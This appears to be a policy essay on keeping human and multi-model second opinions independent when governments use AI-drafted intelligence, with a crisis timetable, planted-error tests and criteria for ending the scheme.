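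The ombuds, who hears complaints, holds no other job in ODNI and can open an inquiry. Analysts in other agencies normally have to try their own agency's procedure first, unless they fear it will not keep their names confidential. But an analyst who thinks the Director is distorting intelligence has to complain to the ombuds, who reports to one of the Director's deputies.

British reforms relied more on encouraging staff to speak up. After the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war reported in 2016, the Ministry of Defence gave planners a handbook with a checklist and advice on how to challenge a plan. The handbook should help an official who already has doubts, but it does not create a second estimate when everyone has the same AI-drafted paper. In the United States, neither Directive 203 nor the 2004 law's provisions on analysis requires any team to work without AI.

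### Buying from several suppliers

Rules on buying AI mostly don't address the need for competing advice. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to avoid contracts that tie them to one AI vendor. An agency can comply by staying able to switch models, even if it never asks two models the same question.

In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) proposes making diversity requirements stricter as the stakes rise. Systems that influence national security, courts or essential infrastructure would face the strictest standards for varied designs, independent testing and human oversight. Less critical systems would face lighter standards, and cities or states could try the approach first. For important decisions, prue suggests "ensemble governance", in which officials combine the outputs of several different models.

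Tiers make sense because a second answer costs money and takes attention, and routine tasks such as filling in a travel form don't need three models. But prue does not explain how a government would measure diversity. prue notes that most leading models have similar designs, so a requirement for varied designs might achieve little. A better requirement would be to measure how correlated the models' errors are, or at least to test the models on the department's own questions. Officials who combine the outputs into one text could also remove the disagreement that ministers most need to see.

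The precedent prue offers has the same weakness. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the Pentagon required that at least two factories be able to make each critical electronic component. This protected the supply if one factory closed. But two factories that make the same chip from the same design will reproduce any flaw in it, so the policy provided redundancy but not diversity.

A tiered rule also has to cover the companies between the model's maker and the government. prue warns that contractors such as Palantir, which serve many agencies, could spread one model's influence through all of them. More suppliers bring their own risk, because each adds software and passwords for an enemy to attack, as *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026) argues. Three tiers might look like this:

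| Decision | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Routine work, such as travel forms | One model, with occasional spot checks |
| Costly but reversible, such as a new subsidy | Two models with a measured error correlation, and an official who compares their answers |
| Hard to reverse, such as mobilization | Two such models and an independent human team |

### How officials can follow the rule and defeat it

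Agencies are likely to comply only on paper wherever inspectors check documents instead of work. ODNI rates intelligence papers against its standards, but in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, van Gelder (2019) questioned whether different raters would give the same score and whether the score measures quality. An inspector of duplicate advice should instead examine the records of when an official sealed each answer and who opened which files, along with the human team's private estimates. If five analysts submit identical "private" estimates every week, they are probably agreeing on them beforehand.

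Ministers could also consult advisers until one gives the answer they want, and model diversity makes this easier. Suppose each adviser has a 20% chance of wrongly predicting that the brigades will go home. A minister who wants that answer has a 20% chance of getting it from one adviser, or from five copies of the same one. With five independent advisers, the chance of getting it from at least one is 67%. The rule should therefore require the list of advisers and the wording of the question to be fixed before anyone answers, and every answer to appear on the page. A minister may still consult someone else, but the page must include that consultation too.

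A slow team can hold up an urgent decision, and an official who opposes the decision can use the team as an excuse to stall. A fixed deadline deals with both problems. If the team has not answered by then, ministers may decide without it, and the space for its estimate on the page stays blank.

Extra advisers can also leave nobody responsible. Each may rely on the others to find mistakes, as Sagan argued about guards, and the minister can later blame all of them. prue expects a human who oversees several models to provide accountability, but that person may only approve a text that software has already blended from the models' answers. The rule should make one named official responsible for keeping the answers separate and one named minister responsible for the decision, without letting either share the blame with a model.

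### A six-hour timetable

The United States lacks a rigorous, routine way of managing foreign policy crises, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *American Crisis Management for a New Era* (2026), which offers planners a checklist and playbooks. A government that wants duplicate advice in a crisis needs a similar procedure written in advance, because officials are unlikely to design a fair one once the crisis has begun.

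Suppose that at 06:00 new images show the two brigades leaving their exercise area for the border. Ministers have until noon to decide whether to call up reservists. The times below are a starting point for rehearsals with one human team and two models from different companies.

| Time | Full procedure | If only one hour remains |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00–06:15 | The duty official writes the question and gives the same original reports to the team and both models | 5 minutes |
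| 06:15–08:15 | Five analysts read the reports and write private estimates; each model answers in three separate sessions, and the official seals its answers | 25 minutes, with the two analysts on duty and one session per model |
| 08:15–08:45 | The team discusses the question and seals a joint judgement | Cut; ministers see both private estimates |
| 08:45–09:00 | The official opens all the answers and writes one line on the main disagreement | 5 minutes |
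| 09:00–10:15 | Officials look for a fact that would settle it and ask the models again without key reports; the team may add a second estimate | 10 minutes for one telephone call; no repeat answers |
| 10:15–11:00 | Each side writes up to 150 words, and the official checks the claims | Cut; each side gives a probability and one reason |
| 11:00–11:45 | Ministers read the page and question each side through the official | 10 minutes, mostly for reading |
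| 11:45–12:00 | The minister decides and writes the reply | 5 minutes |

The short version keeps the separate answers, the original reports and the written reply. It drops the discussion and the polished arguments, which improve the advice but do not make it independent. Letting the analysts start from the AI's answer would save more time than either of these cuts, but it would also do the most damage, since people under time pressure move further towards an AI's advice.

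Both models will probably have answered by 06:30, more than two hours before the team finishes. Ministers will want to see the answers, but if they see them early, they may settle on a view and treat the team's judgement as an interruption. The official should therefore keep the answers sealed until 08:45. If one warns of an attack within hours, the official should pass that answer on at once.

In the one-hour version, the team has no time to choose carefully among hundreds of reports. It should still pick its own from a list of titles, because one official's selection could mislead all three advisers. The analysts can divide the list between them, but both should read any report that either finds alarming. If the answers still conflict at the end of the hour, ministers could prefer a step they can reverse, such as warning reservists to expect orders.

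Staffing limits the procedure more than computing does. Ten analysts, each working about 35 hours a week after allowing for leave, can keep two people on duty around the clock. The two on duty can answer routine questions between emergencies, while three colleagues stay within half an hour's travel. If the team works only office hours, the government has no human second opinion on a crisis that starts at midnight.

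### Testing with planted errors

The surest way to find out whether the procedure catches mistakes is a planted-error test. A controller outside the team adds known errors to exercise papers and counts how many of them ministers, or officials playing ministers, ask about before deciding.

If analysts ask about 15 of 30 planted errors, the catch rate is 50%, with a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/30)). The true rate could plausibly be from 32% to 68%. With about 100 errors, the margin falls to 10 points. Those errors need to be spread over many exercises, because whether ten errors in one file are caught may depend on how tired one analyst is.

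A single catch rate does not show which part of the procedure failed. Suppose the team noticed 21 of the 30 errors, the official put 17 of those on the ministers' page, and ministers asked about 15. The team missed nine errors, the official left out four, and ministers did not ask about two. Better analysts could reduce the team's misses, but only a better page or a more attentive minister would reduce the other two numbers.

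The controller should plant different kinds of error, because each tests a different safeguard:

- A false report in the file that everyone reads tests whether all the advisers fail together.
- A wrong date in one model's answer tests whether anybody checks the sources.
- A sound objection, which the controller asks one analyst to submit, tests whether a correct warning reaches ministers.

The test also needs papers without errors, or a team could score 100% by objecting to everything. If the team objects to 12 of 60 error-free papers, its false-alarm rate is 20%, give or take 10 percentage points.

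Catching half the errors may be a poor result or a good one, depending on how many the ministry would have caught anyway. The controller should therefore give the same papers to the ministry's ordinary reviewers. Suppose they catch 8 of the 30 errors and the new procedure catches 15, including 7 of those 8. The new procedure catches 8 errors that the ordinary reviewers miss, and misses 1 that they catch. If the two were equally good, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur only about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the procedure helps, even though the margin of error on its catch rate is wide.

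Participants who know about a test will probably take more care than usual, so the controller should mix the papers into regular training without announcing which contain errors. The controller should also use real mistakes from the ministry's archive rather than have an AI invent them all, since a model may produce mainly errors that models can detect. Every false report has to stay in the exercise system, because an invented troop movement that reached a real briefing could cause the crisis that the scheme is meant to prevent.

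### Testing with past cases

Planted errors can't include the mistakes a cabinet should fear most, which are the ones nobody has imagined. Past cases contain some of these, so the ministry can reconstruct the file that analysts had on a particular day, without anything that arrived later, and ask a new team and both models for a forecast.

Famous crises make poor tests because models and analysts may have learned how they ended. The ministry should use obscure cases from its own secret archive and change the names. After each forecast, it can ask the participant to guess the country and year. If a model guesses correctly, the controller should discard its result for that case.

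If half the past cases in the test end in an invasion, analysts will learn to predict invasions. The ministry should instead include every border deployment from a given period, including the dozens that ended with the troops going home. That may leave only four real attacks. A team that warned of three of them would have a catch rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 99%. Past cases are therefore more useful for finding out why a team missed a warning than for estimating how often it will miss one.

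### Results that should change or end the scheme

Ministers should agree on what would count as failure before the first test, when nobody yet has a result to defend. The thresholds in this table are judgements that a government could adjust.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Over 100 planted errors, the human team catches no more than ordinary reviewers | Change its members and sources; close it if the next 100 show the same |
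| Over 400 sealed forecasts, the team's errors correlate with the first model's as closely as the second model's do | Look for AI in the team's material; if the correlation stays high, a second model gives similar protection for less money |
| The second model catches almost nothing that the team misses | Drop the second model and spend the money on analysts |
| The team finds errors, but fewer than half reach ministers | Keep the team and replace the route |
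| More than one rehearsal in five misses its deadline | Cut steps or hire staff |
| Ministers use the emergency exception for more than a fifth of listed decisions | Shorten the list or enlarge the team |

The auditor should do the scoring, rather than the departments that the team criticizes. It should also publish the results, with secret details removed. Otherwise, a government that dislikes the team could close it and cite a test that nobody else has seen.

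A year without a disagreement should not count as failure. In the earlier example, the model and the human team are each wrong on 10% of questions, with a correlation of 0.2, and they disagree on 144 questions in 1,000. At that rate, a team that completed eight full assessments a year would have about a 29% chance of agreeing with the model on all eight. If ministers closed the team as soon as a year passed without a disagreement, a team that worked as intended would have less than an even chance of lasting three years.
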